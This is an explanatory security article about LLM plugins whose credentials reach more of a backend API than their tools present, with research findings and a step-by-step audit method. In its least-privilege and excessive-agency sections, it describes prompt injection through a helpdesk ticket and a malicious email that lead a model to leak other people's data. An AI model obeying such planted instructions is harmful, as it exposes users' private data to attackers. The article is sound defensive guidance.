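# LLM plugins that can reach more of a backend API than they show: risks and least-privilege design

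## What an LLM plugin is and how it calls an API

An LLM plugin is a connector that lets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, call an outside service. A language model on its own only produces text. With a plugin, it can look up an order or file a bug report, because other software finds the requests for action in that text and carries them out. The term covers the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, the Actions that OpenAI later added to custom GPTs, servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and sets of functions that a developer describes to a model in code.

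The outside service nearly always has an API (application programming interface), a set of operations that other programs can use over the web. An operation, also called an endpoint, is one HTTP method on one path. For instance, `GET /tickets/{id}` fetches a ticket and `DELETE /tickets/{id}` deletes one. Many services publish an OpenAPI document (unrelated to OpenAI), a machine-readable list of their operations from which software can generate a plugin's functions. Callers identify themselves with a credential, which is an API key or a token. A token may carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `tickets:read`.

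A plugin typically offers the model a few of the API's operations but holds a credential that works for many more. Leaving an operation off the model's list does not disable it, which creates much of the risk in plugins for large APIs.

### One request, from question to answer

At a fictional helpdesk company, employees use a chat application that contains a language model, and a plugin connects the model to the company's ticket API. An employee types, "What is happening with ticket 4812?"

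Before the model can use a plugin, the chat application (the host) has to find out what the plugin offers. In MCP, a component of the host called the client sends the plugin server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools. A tool is a callable function with a name, a description in ordinary language and a parameter schema, which defines the inputs the function accepts. The host places these definitions in the model's input next to the employee's question. The plugin's developer decides what goes on the list, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets the list vary with the authorization on the request, so that a caller sees only the tools its scopes permit. The host cannot easily check whether a description is true, and the specification requires clients to treat annotations, the optional labels on a tool's behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

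Now the model writes a call:

```json
{"name": "get_ticket", "arguments": {"id": 4812}}
```

The model chooses which tool to use and what arguments to pass. MCP's designers intended this and describe tools as "model-controlled". But the model has no network connection or API key, so it can't call the API itself. It only produces a line of text, which the host can still discard.

Whether the host asks the user before making a call depends on how its makers built it. Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, that the client show the inputs before sending them, and that it ask for confirmation on sensitive operations. The specification uses SHOULD for all of these, so none is required. Hosts identify sensitive operations largely from labels. OpenAI's *Plugins*, the current rules for its plugin directory, requires developers to mark tools that create, change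 or delete data, so that the client can ask the user first, and names wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. The check therefore depends on the tool's own developer labeling it correctly. A review before publication catches some false labels, but a company that connects its own private server to its own host may have no such review.

If the host lets the call through, it sends a `tools/call` request to the plugin server. Here the obligations are stricter. Servers MUST validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. A call to a tool that does not exist gets an error. For a tool that does exist, the server's code decides which operation the name stands for, builds an HTTP request and attaches the plugin's credential:

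```http
GET /tickets/4812
Authorization: Bearer <the plugin's key>
```

The backend, the service that runs the API, does the last check. It verifies that the plugin's key is valid and permits this operation. Unless the plugin also sends something that identifies the employee, the backend can't tell whether that employee may read ticket 4812.

The plugin server turns the HTTP response into a tool result, and the host adds that result to the model's input. Whatever the backend returns therefore becomes part of what the model reads before it answers the employee or writes another call. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* gives an example of chained calls in which a user asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington. The first operation turns latitude and longitude into a forecast office and grid coordinates, and the model passes those values to a second operation, which returns the forecast. The model can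 also use errors to revise a call. MCP separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, from execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format, and recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

### The formats since 2023

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023. Within a day, Willison had built one for Datasette, his open-source program for publishing data, as he described in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023). He could build it quickly because Datasette already had an API that ran database queries, and the plugin was a thin layer on top. A plugin of that generation consisted of an OpenAPI document and a manifest that resembled an app-store listing (Anderson, *Peeking under the hood with ChatGPT plugins*, 2023).

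OpenAI took plugins off the ChatGPT home screen on November 6, 2023, Gizmodo reported, and developers complained. OpenAI ended new conversations with plugins on March 19, 2024, and existing ones on April 9, according to a notice on its forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a purpose, took over from plugins and call APIs through Actions. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, an Action consists of an authentication setting and an OpenAPI document. The authentication can be none, an API key, or OAuth, in which each user signs in with their own account. The OpenAPI document specifies the server, its endpoints and their parameters. Actions are being phased out as well. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs in Enterprise workspaces; the standard date is December 11, 2026, with February 11, 2027, for some. Actions do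 not carry over automatically to the replacement.

The replacement is also called a plugin. In OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, the word means a package that can contain skills (instructions and resources for repeated work), an MCP server, or both. According to OpenAI's change log, these packages worked only in Codex, its coding product, when they launched in March 2026; ChatGPT and Codex now share one directory.

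Anthropic published MCP as an open standard in November 2024. An MCP server describes each tool directly, so it needs no OpenAPI document, though developers can generate the tools from one. The July 28, 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Older tutorials that start with an `initialize` message are out of date on this point. The protocol still uses a tool list, structured calls and results.

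The call follows the same path in each of these formats, but who handles the step between the model and the API differs. With a 2023 plugin or a GPT Action, ChatGPT does the plugin server's work, building the HTTP request from the OpenAPI document and attaching the credential that the developer configured. With MCP, the developer runs a separate server and can add their own checks there. A developer who points an Action straight at an existing API can set limits only in the OpenAPI document, the credential and the API itself.

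### Presented, reachable and excess operations

A tool definition in MCP has fields for a name, a title, a description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations, but none for the permissions of the API key the tool uses. Finding out what a plugin can do therefore requires checking both its tool definitions and its key's permissions.

Presented operations are those the plugin's tools show the model. Reachable operations are those someone can carry out through the plugin, with its credential, or at its backend address. Excess operations are reachable but not presented.

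The helpdesk company's API has 120 operations, and its plugin presents eight of them. Six read data by searching for and fetching tickets, comments, customer profiles and help articles. The other two write data, one by adding a comment and the other by changing a ticket's status. The plugin has a single API key, which is valid for all 120 operations.

| Kind of operation | In the API | Presented | Excess |
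|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 62 | 6 | 56 |
| Write | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Administrative | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Debug | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Internal | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 8 | 112 |

The model cannot use an excess operation just by calling it. If the model writes a call to a `delete_user` tool that does not exist, the plugin server returns an error and nothing else happens. One of the 112 excess operations can be used only if a flaw lets a tool's input alter the HTTP request, an unauthorized person has a copy of the key, or the operation does not require a key. The count measures how much damage such a failure could do, but gives little indication of how likely the failure is.

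The 56 read and 28 write operations in the last column are ordinary product features that the plugin doesn't need. The other three kinds exist for different reasons, which affects what an auditor should expect of them.

**Administrative operations** let the people who run the service create and remove accounts, change roles, issue keys and set retention periods. The company's own management console usually performs them through the same API that handles everything else. They are a legitimate, permanent part of the API and often appear in its public documentation. The API is supposed to protect them by checking the caller's role.

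**Debug operations** help the engineers who build a service inspect it while it runs. One might return the current configuration, and another might replay a failed job or make the logs more detailed. Engineers often add them in a hurry, and they stay because no one is assigned to remove them and leaving them in breaks nothing. They tend to return more information than any customer should see, and a production system may not need them at all.

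**Internal operations** serve other programs. In the helpdesk company, the billing system might fetch the number of active seats every night, and a search indexer might pull every changed ticket. Companies that split their software into several services commonly connect them over HTTP. The developer of an internal operation may leave out any check on the user, assuming that only the company's own machines can connect, but a plugin server is often one of those machines.

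The three kinds can overlap in practice. For example, an operation that rebuilds the search index could count as any of them, depending on who calls it. For the helpdesk API, each operation appears under only one kind.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The helpdesk plugin needs eight operations, so its key should work only for those eight. A stolen key or a flaw in the plugin would then expose eight operations instead of 120. Restricting the key doesn't protect operations that accept requests without one, which is why the definition of "reachable" lists the backend address separately.

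A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose an employee in sales may read only sales tickets, but asks the plugin for ticket 977, a complaint to the personnel department. The plugin server sends `GET /tickets/977` with its own key, the backend accepts the valid key, and the complaint appears in the chat. This used no excess operation, since fetching a ticket is one of the eight presented operations. A shorter tool list or a narrower key of the same type would not have prevented it; the employee's own permissions had to be checked. The Model Context Protocol gives similar advice about identifiers that a server issues to keep track of a shopping basket or browser session. It describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability" and recommends that the server check the caller's authorization against it on every call.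 Ticket numbers should be checked in the same way.

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes the model act on an attacker's instructions. In the helpdesk, it could arrive in a ticket. A customer writes an ordinary complaint and adds a paragraph telling the model to copy another customer's details into a comment that the attacker can read. When an employee later asks for a summary of the day's tickets, the tool result brings that paragraph into the model's input. If the model follows it, the next call is a genuine `add_comment` made with the plugin's own key, even though the employee asked only for a summary. The plugin is again a confused deputy, this time for someone who never had access to the chat.

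Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time in the August 2026 list of LLM risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software vulnerabilities. By recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had simply found easier routes. In either case, OWASP's design advice is to assume that the model will sooner or later follow an instruction it should not, and to limit in advance what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

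### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction, such as an attack, a badly worded prompt or a weak model. The entry attributes the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

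Excessive functionality means that a plugin contains functions its purpose does not require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer chooses a third-party extension to read documents, but the extension can also modify and delete them. In another, a team tries a plugin during development and replaces it with a better one, but leaves the old plugin available to the model. OWASP also includes a tool meant to run one specific shell command that fails to block others, so a single entry on the tool list allows an unlimited number of actions.

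An extension has excessive permissions when its credential allows more than the extension needs. For example, an extension that only reads from a database may connect under an identity that can also update, insert and delete. An extension that works on behalf of individual users may log in with one privileged account that can open everybody's files, as in the case of the salesman and ticket 977. An extension has excessive autonomy when it can take a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, without independent approval.

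OWASP uses one example to illustrate excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. An assistant summarizes a person's incoming email, but its plugin can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A plugin that could only read mail would have prevented this, as would a login with a read-only scope or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. A limit on the rate of outgoing mail would only have reduced the damage. Any one of the first three measures would have been enough, but it makes sense to apply more than one because each can fail. A developer may add a send function in a later version, an administrator may grant a wider scope to fix an unrelated fault, or a tired user may approve everything.

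Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 list to third in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Bargury supports the project and has a commercial interest in the subject, so his statement is weaker evidence than the incident data would be.

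The helpdesk plugin does fairly well on functionality because all eight of its tools serve its purpose. Its autonomy depends on the host, which may or may not ask before posting a comment. Its serious fault is in its permissions, which a reviewer who read only the tool list would miss.

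## Why plugins present only part of the API beneath them

The helpdesk plugin presents 8 operations but holds a key for all 120, a gap that can arise without anyone making a mistake. Its developer wrapped the company's existing API because building a narrower one would have cost more. The developer kept the tool list short because a long list takes up room in the model's input and makes the model more likely to choose the wrong tool. The company then issued its ordinary kind of key, which works for a whole account.

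### Wrapping an API that already exists

To make a plugin that can reach only eight operations, a developer could build a second, smaller API with its own keys and access checks, and then maintain it. Wrapping the existing API takes a few lines per tool:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def get_ticket(id: int):
    """Fetch one ticket by its number."""
    return api.get(f"/tickets/{id}")
```

Here `api` is a client object that attaches the plugin's key to every request. The rest of the helpdesk plugin consists of seven similar functions. The code contains no reference to the API's other 112 operations, and it does not limit what the key can access.

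Most of the evidence on how developers build plugins comes from Mastouri et al. (2025), who studied official MCP servers in *From REST to MCP*. REST is the usual style of web API, and the helpdesk API follows it. They used Anthropic's official catalogue, as it stood in July 2025, to narrow 345 candidate servers to 116, requiring each to have a publicly documented REST API behind it and at least ten GitHub stars. Two of the 116 build their tools from each user's settings, so the researchers could not list those tools and analyzed the other 114.

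In 87 of the 114 servers, every tool called the vendor's REST API, and in another 14 some tools did, for a total of 88.6%. This probably overstates the share among MCP servers in general, because the sample included only servers with a documented REST API behind them.

Of the 87 servers that relied wholly on a REST API, 80 (92%) consisted only of thin wrappers. Mastouri et al. defined these as tools that turn their parameters into a request, send it and return the response, with at most routine handling of logins, paging and errors. Only three of the 87 servers added controls such as caching, rate limits or cleaning of responses. The MCP specification requires some of these controls, so either most of these servers don't meet it or their developers rely on the vendor's API to supply them. In a thin wrapper, most of the limits have to come from the key and the backend.

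Generating the wrappers automatically takes even less work. Mastouri et al. wrote a program that turns every operation in an OpenAPI document into a tool, so the developer only has to fill in the credentials. It produced 8,890 tools from the documents of 77 APIs. The researchers ran a sample of 2,190, and 1,666 (76%) worked. Most of the failures came from errors in the documents, such as a missing description of the login. After a second program repaired many of those errors, 2,063 of the 2,190 (94.2%) worked. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test environment for AI agents, also has one tool for every endpoint of the Azure, GitLab and RocketChat APIs.

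Vendors rarely generate the plugins they publish from an OpenAPI document. In the thin-wrapper servers, clients generated this way account for only 111 of 2,436 tools (4.6%). Plugins sit on top of large APIs because wrapping an API is easy, but if that were the only cause, vendors would present the whole API.

### What a long tool list costs

Each request to the model includes the definitions of all available tools, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes. These definitions use part of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

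GitHub's MCP server became the standard example of how much context tool definitions can use. In August 2025, Willison cited the programmer Geoffrey Huntley's estimate that it defined 93 tools and took up 55,000 tokens. Huntley estimated that a coding assistant running on Claude 4 had about 176,000 usable tokens, so this one plugin used almost a third of them before the user had typed anything. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) listed 35 tools and about 26,000 tokens for the same server. Adding servers for Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk brought the total to 58 tools and about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic had seen tool definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

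The 35 GitHub tools average about 740 tokens each. Simpler tools use fewer. Anthropic elsewhere puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each. At those rates, a helpdesk plugin with a tool for each of the 120 operations would use between 24,000 and 89,000 tokens, compared with 1,600 to 6,000 for its current eight tools.

The two counts describe different versions of GitHub's server. In October 2025, GitHub set the default configuration to the five most-used groups of tools (GitHub, 2025). Later that month, it merged 13 functions into four tools. One of them, `pull_request_review_write`, has a `method` parameter that selects whether to create, submit or delete a review. In January 2026, GitHub merged its project-management tools in the same way, which cut that group's token use by about 23,000, or half (GitHub, 2026).

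Merging tools shortens the list, but the model can still do everything it could before, such as delete a pending review. An auditor who compares the number of tools in two versions of a plugin could easily mistake the shorter list for a reduction in what the plugin can do. The auditor could also misjudge the effect of dropping a group from the default configuration, which does remove its tools from the list, but a user can restore them by changing a setting.

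Long tool lists also lead to worse choices. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, GitHub describes cutting its programming assistant's built-in tools from about 40 to a core of 13. With the full set, the assistant's success rate on benchmarks such as SWE-Lancer was 2 to 5 percentage points lower. It ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called unnecessary ones. These are a company's tests of its own product, and the tools were not API wrappers. Still, GitHub changed the product because of the results, and most APIs have far more than 40 operations.

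In internal tests, Anthropic compared loading every definition in a large tool library at the start with letting the model search for the tools it needed. Searching raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that models are getting better at handling long tool lists. Opus 4.5 is now old, so the current gain may be smaller still. Anthropic nevertheless states in its current documentation, *Tool search tool*, that models become worse at picking the right tool beyond 30 to 50 tools. OpenAI advises developers to keep each group to fewer than ten functions.

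Independent results also suggest that having more tools can lower accuracy, but they are harder to interpret. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of AI agents that operate a computer, accuracy dropped sharply on tasks where the agent had many tools. But accuracy also tended to fall on those tasks when the agent had no tools and could use only the screen, so the tasks were harder to begin with. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a study of scientific problem-solving, increasing the library from 100 to 500 tools did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper's explanation is that near-duplicates crowd out the correct tool. That should apply to APIs too, which often have several operations that differ only in whether they act on a user, a team or a whole organization.

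Tool search weakens the reason for keeping lists short. With Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps three to five others, and the system loads the full definitions of other tools when a search matches them. This typically saves more than 85% of the tokens that definitions use, and a single request can include up to 10,000 tools. Definitions still use some tokens, and in June 2026 GitHub's *Getting more from each token* described work to reduce the definitions that Copilot repeats on every turn. But a vendor that once had to choose 30 operations can now offer several hundred.

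Loading tool definitions only as the model finds them would reduce the number of excess operations by presenting more of them, but the number of reachable operations would stay the same. It also makes the presented operations harder to count, because a log of the model's opening input might show four tools when the model can find and call 400. An auditor needs the complete list of definitions, which the developer still sends with each request, marked for later loading.

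### Keys that cover a whole account

The short tool list would matter less if each plugin's API key allowed only the calls its tools make. Before LLM plugins, customers typically used API keys in their own software, which might need any part of the API, so a key that worked for the whole account suited them. A plugin developer who asks the same vendor for a key may well get one that works for the whole account too.

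How often this happens is uncertain. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, write that MCP tools often have more authority than they need. This is a general judgment rather than a measurement, and all three work for companies that sell security or MCP management products. They also note that MCP had no standard authentication at first. Support for OAuth, which lets users grant limited permissions, was added only in March 2025, and authentication remained optional after that. Developers who wrote servers in the first months had little to use except a key in a configuration file.

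Mastouri et al. recorded which kind of credential each of the 87 fully REST-backed servers uses:

| Credential | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 42 | 48.3% |
| Bearer token | 15 | 17.2% |
| Several credentials together, such as a key and a secret | 11 | 12.6% |
| OAuth 2.0 | 9 | 10.3% |
| Cloud or command-line login | 9 | 10.3% |
| Username and password | 1 | 1.1% |

The type of a credential does not determine how much access it gives. A vendor may let customers restrict an API key to a few operations, and an OAuth token can carry permission for everything. But the table shows that nearly half of these plugins use the same type of credential as the helpdesk plugin, and only about a tenth use the type designed for granting limited access.

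Of the 87 servers, however, 44 run only on the user's own computer, where the key will normally belong to that user. An employee who asks such a plugin for a colleague's confidential ticket gets only what they could already see, so the problem of ticket 977 does not arise. The key may still permit far more than the eight operations. The helpdesk company, where all employees share one server and one key, has both problems.

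Disabling a tool doesn't change the permissions of the server's key, so a user who disables a deletion tool to be safe has still given the server a key that may be able to delete. Mastouri et al. found that 23 of the 87 servers (26.4%) let users choose which tools to enable, while the other 64 offer everything at startup. The servers with a choice have a median of 35 tools, against 16 for the rest, which is consistent with developers adding filters when lists become unwieldy. In December 2025, GitHub added a request header that lets users name the tools they want, and presented it as a way to save context (GitHub, 2025).

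GitHub's server sometimes limits its tool list to what the user's token permits. With one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens, the server checks the token's scopes and hides any tool they do not cover. With a newer fine-grained token, according to GitHub, the server shows all its tools and the API refuses calls that the token does not permit. The model may then see a tool that always fails, so the tool list can overstate what a plugin can do as well as understate it.

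### How much of their APIs plugins present

Of the REST-backed servers, 42 had a publicly available OpenAPI document for the API beneath them. Together, these documents list 6,966 operations. Mastouri et al. measured each server's coverage, the share of operations in its document that match at least one tool.

Three of the researchers first matched tools to API operations by hand on ten randomly chosen servers, which had 298 tools and 857 operations. They worked independently, then settled their disagreements. They then gave the same instructions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. On average, 90% of the operations it chose for a tool were right, and it found 84% of those the researchers had chosen. For 78% of tools, it chose exactly the same set. The researchers considered this accurate enough to use the model for the remaining servers. Because the model missed slightly more matches than it wrongly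 added, the true coverage is probably a little higher than reported. If those averages held for all the servers, correcting for this would add about one percentage point to the pooled figure.

Both the researchers and the model relied mainly on names, descriptions and parameters, because many tools call the API through a software library that hides the endpoint. The results therefore describe what the tools appear to do, and a tool whose code calls an extra, undisclosed operation might not show up in them.

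The median coverage was 19%. Half of the servers present less than about a fifth of their API, and only five present all of it. Coverage falls as APIs grow, though not smoothly:

| Size of the API | Servers | Median coverage | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 operations | 10 | 68% | 63% |
| Over 25, up to the median size | 11 | 14% | 33% |
| Above the median size, up to 300 | 13 | 19% | 18% |
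| Over 300 | 8 | 6% | not given |

The two middle groups are small, so the five-point difference between their medians could easily be due to chance. The difference between the smallest and largest APIs is much too large to be due to chance. The helpdesk plugin covers 8 of 120 operations (6.7%), which is low for an API of that size but normal for the largest ones.

Across all 42 servers, tools covered 1,013 of the 6,966 operations, or 14.5%. This pooled figure is lower than the median because large APIs count for more in it, and their coverage tends to be low. The eight largest APIs together have at least 2,408 operations, more than a third of the total, and their median coverage is 6%. The ten smallest have high coverage but together have at most 250 operations, less than 4% of the total, so they hardly affect the pooled figure. The mean coverage, 32.4%, is higher than both the median and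 the pooled figure because a few servers present nearly everything.

The median is the better guide to what a typical plugin presents. For the question of how many operations sit behind plugins unseen, the pooled count is more useful, since it leaves 5,953 operations without a tool. Mastouri et al. give coverage for each type of HTTP method, and multiplying it out shows what those are:

| Type of operation | Documented | With a tool | Without a tool |
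|---|---|---|---|
| Read (GET) | 3,418 | 663 | 2,755 |
| Create or change (POST, PUT, PATCH) | 2,679 | 293 | 2,386 |
| Delete (DELETE) | 867 | 57 | 810 |

Judging by HTTP method, more than half of the operations without a tool can create, change or delete something. The real share is somewhat lower, because some APIs use POST for searches.

On average, servers omit 95% of authorization operations (roles and permissions), 94% of authentication operations (tokens and credentials), 90% of settings operations and 89% of user management operations, counting only the APIs that have each category. The average is about 68% for all operations and 59% for analytics. Mastouri et al. conclude that developers deliberately leave out the sensitive categories, since trimming an API at random would remove each category at about the same rate. They also built an automatic filter based on these patterns.

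The evidence supports selection, but caution about security is only one possible motive. A developer who includes whatever people are likely to ask for in a chat would produce much the same list, because few people ask an assistant to reassign roles or change login settings. The motive matters to an auditor because a developer who left out the role operations as dangerous may also have restricted the key, whereas one who never thought about them probably did not. The omission isn't total, since about 12 of 209 authorization operations and 11 of 201 authentication operations across the 42 servers do have a tool.

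Any such percentage depends on which versions of the API and the plugin are counted. For GitHub, the 2026 revision of *From REST to MCP* gives over 600 operations and 51 tools in its introduction, but 1,114 operations in its results. The larger count comes from a copy of GitHub's OpenAPI document that Mastouri et al. accessed in January 2026. The 51 tools equal at most 8.5% of the operations by the first count and 4.6% by the second. Neither percentage is coverage as the study defines it, because a merged tool covers several operations. The ratio changes again with the 93 tools of August 2025 or the 35 of November 2025. A percentage for GitHub should therefore include the month and source of both counts.

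### What coverage leaves out

Mastouri et al. counted only documented operations. Vendors publish OpenAPI documents for their customers, so these may well omit debug and internal operations. If the helpdesk company documented everything except those two kinds, its public document would list 104 operations. The study's method would then put the plugin's coverage at 7.7% and miss 16 operations, including some that an auditor would most want to know about.

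The documents can also be wrong about what they list. In 8 of the 77 APIs used to test the generator, the login information was missing or incorrect. In two, the document made the API look more exposed than it was by marking operations as open to anyone when the server required a credential. The tests were unlikely to catch the opposite error, where the document marks an operation as protected but the server leaves it open, because that would not have made a generated tool fail.

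The study also did not measure what the credentials permit. Suppose a second company runs the same helpdesk software with the same eight tools, but gives its plugin a key that works only for those eight operations. A thief could do far less with that key than with the first company's, yet Mastouri et al.'s method would give both plugins the same coverage because their tool lists are identical.

So an operation's absence from the tool list does not show whether the plugin's key permits it. Plugins' keys may already permit many of the 810 delete operations that have no tool. Others may require a separate login or an administrator's role that the key lacks. Finding out requires checking each key against each operation.

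## How to list every operation a plugin can reach

To check what a plugin's key permits, an auditor first needs a complete list of operations. The tool list and the OpenAPI document can both leave some out, so the audit builds several lists and compares them:

1. Record every tool the plugin offers.
2. Trace each tool to the backend requests it can send.
3. Take the full table of routes from the API's code or gateway.
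4. Find out which routes the plugin's credential permits and which need no credential.
5. Remove the presented operations from the reachable ones.

### Recording the tool list

In MCP, the auditor sends a `tools/list` request and saves the reply. If the server splits a long list into pages, the reply includes a `nextCursor` value for fetching the next page, and an auditor who stops at the first page will miss tools. Because the list can depend on the caller's scopes, the auditor should record it once for each kind of account, along with the date and the server's version.

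The list can also change over time. Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, each reply has included a `ttlMs` value, a hint about how long a client may reuse the list. The specification's example is five minutes. A chat application may therefore display a slightly outdated list, so it is better to ask the server directly. According to the protocol's change log, the same revision stopped servers from varying the list between connections. If a server still follows an older revision, it is worth repeating the request on a new connection.

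Some tools work without appearing in the reply. PortSwigger, which makes software for testing web security, explains in *MCP server vulnerabilities* that a server might hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. It also points out that an MCP server accepts requests from any client, not only from AI assistants. The auditor should therefore compare the reply with the plugin's source code and include any tools that a user can turn on in the settings. In the helpdesk plugin's code, each tool has an `@mcp.tool()` line above it.

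MCP servers can offer resources as well as tools. A resource is data, such as a file, that a client can fetch by its address. The Model Context Protocol warns that tools may return links to resources that do not appear in the server's resource list. If the server fetches a resource from the backend, the operation it uses belongs in the inventory too.

A 2023 plugin or a GPT Action has no separate tool list, so the auditor starts from the OpenAPI document that the developer gave ChatGPT.

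### Tracing each tool to its backend requests

Next, the auditor finds the code behind each tool and writes down the HTTP method, host, path and credential that it uses. This takes a minute for the helpdesk's `get_ticket`, but longer when a software library hides the path. In that case the auditor can run the plugin against a test copy of the API, call each tool and read the requests in the API's log.

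The log only contains requests that the test triggered, so for a merged tool such as GitHub's `pull_request_review_write`, the auditor has to try every value of the `method` parameter. Log entries from remote servers are now easier to match to tools, because Model Context Protocol (2026) requires each HTTP request to carry the tool's name in an `Mcp-Name` header, which a gateway can record without reading the message body.

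The auditor also needs to know where each parameter ends up. A parameter that sets the host, path or method can change which operation the backend carries out, whereas the text of a comment, which goes into the request body, doesn't. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* describes a 2026 flaw of this type in the MCP tools for Contentful, a content management service. The export and import tools accepted a `host` value from the model and sent requests to that host with the server's access token attached. An inventory that recorded only "exports a space" for the export tool would have missed the flaw.

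Some tools accept free-form queries, such as the MCP specification's example `execute_sql`, which runs any SQL query the model writes on a Google Cloud database. The operations it can reach depend entirely on what the plugin's database login allows. A tool that takes any API path as a parameter has the same problem. The excess calculation doesn't work for these tools, because a description like "run any query" covers everything the tool can reach, so the calculated excess is zero. The auditor should mark such a tool as unbounded and list the permissions of its login instead.

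### Finding every route

A route connects an operation's method and path to the backend code that handles it. Web frameworks keep routes in a table, and many can print it. Printing the table from the running program is more reliable than searching the source code, because a library may add its own routes, such as a health check.

Many companies also put a gateway in front of their services to receive and forward requests. Its configuration lists the routes that outsiders can use, which may be fewer than the code contains. The auditor needs both lists because a plugin server inside the company's network may connect to the backend directly, bypassing the gateway's restrictions. If the gateway forwards everything under a certain path to another service, the auditor also needs that service's route table.

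The helpdesk company's public OpenAPI document lists 104 operations, and its route table adds the 8 debug and 8 internal ones, for a total of 120. Generating the document from the code would help keep it current, but frameworks often let developers exclude routes from it.

An auditor whose plugin uses another company's API can't print that API's route table. The best sources are then the vendor's documentation and its list of permissions, which give a minimum count because some routes may be undocumented. The auditor can ask the vendor about undocumented routes, but should not search a live service for them without the vendor's permission.

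### Checking what the credential permits

The plugin's configuration identifies the key, and the vendor's management console may show the key's role or scopes. Scope names are too vague to use as an inventory. A scope called `tickets:write` might cover adding a comment, merging two tickets and deleting one, so the auditor should list the operations that each scope permits.

Documentation about permissions can be wrong, as the errors Mastouri et al. found in OpenAPI documents suggest, so it is worth testing. The auditor uses a test copy of the system with invented data, because running the test on the live system would delete real tickets. The copy must have the same roles and access rules as the live system, or the results won't apply there. The auditor sends a request for each of the 120 operations with the plugin's key, then again without any key. A short script can send these 240 requests.

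The backend's status codes need some interpretation:

| Reply | What it means for the inventory |
|---|---|
| 200 to 299 | The backend carried out or accepted the request |
| 400 | The input was wrong, and the backend may not have checked permissions yet |
| 401 | The backend wants a valid credential |
| 403 | The backend refuses this caller |
| 404 | The route or record does not exist, or the backend is hiding it from this caller |

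An auditor who counts every 400 and 404 response as a refusal will underestimate what the key can do. The auditor needs to retry the operations that returned those codes, using valid input and an existing record.

### Calculating the excess

The calculation is a comparison of two lists:

```text
excess = reachable − presented

reachable = operations the plugin's own requests can trigger
          + operations its credential permits
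          + operations the backend accepts without a credential
          (counting each operation once)
```

For the helpdesk plugin, the key permits all 120 operations, so the other two lines add nothing new. Removing the 8 presented operations leaves 112. The answer depends on where the list of operations came from:

| Source of the list | Operations found | Presented | Excess found |
|---|---|---|---|
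| The plugin's tool list | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The public OpenAPI document | 104 | 8 | 96 |
| The backend's route table | 120 | 8 | 112 |

The public document covers 96 of the 112 excess operations, but the 16 it leaves out include two of the four most harmful operations in the ranking below.

The minus sign means removing entries from a list, which can give a different answer from subtracting totals. Suppose the key worked for every operation except changing a ticket's status, one of the eight presented operations. That would leave 119 reachable operations, and subtracting 8 would give 111. But only seven of the presented operations are among those 119, so the true excess is still 112.

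### Ranking the excess by harm

An excess of 112 doesn't indicate how serious the problem is. A plugin with 56 excess operations that read published help articles is safer than a plugin with one that issues new API keys. For each excess operation, the auditor should ask what the worst result would be, how many people it would affect and whether the company could undo it. A few of the helpdesk's operations might rank like this, from most to least harmful:

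| Operation | Kind | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| `POST /keys` | Administrative | Creates a key that works after the company cancels the plugin's own |
| `PUT /users/{id}/role` | Administrative | Makes any account an administrator |
| `GET /debug/config` | Debug | Reveals passwords that the service uses for other systems |
| `GET /internal/changed-tickets` | Internal | Copies every recent ticket, including personnel complaints |
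| `DELETE /tickets/{id}` | Write | Destroys one ticket, which a backup may restore |
| `GET /articles/{id}/history` | Read | Shows earlier drafts of a help article |

Operations that grant new authority come first because whoever uses one can then use most of the others, even after the company replaces the plugin's key. The order is partly a matter of judgment. A company that keeps no passwords in its configuration could move the debug operation down, and one without backups should move the delete operation up.

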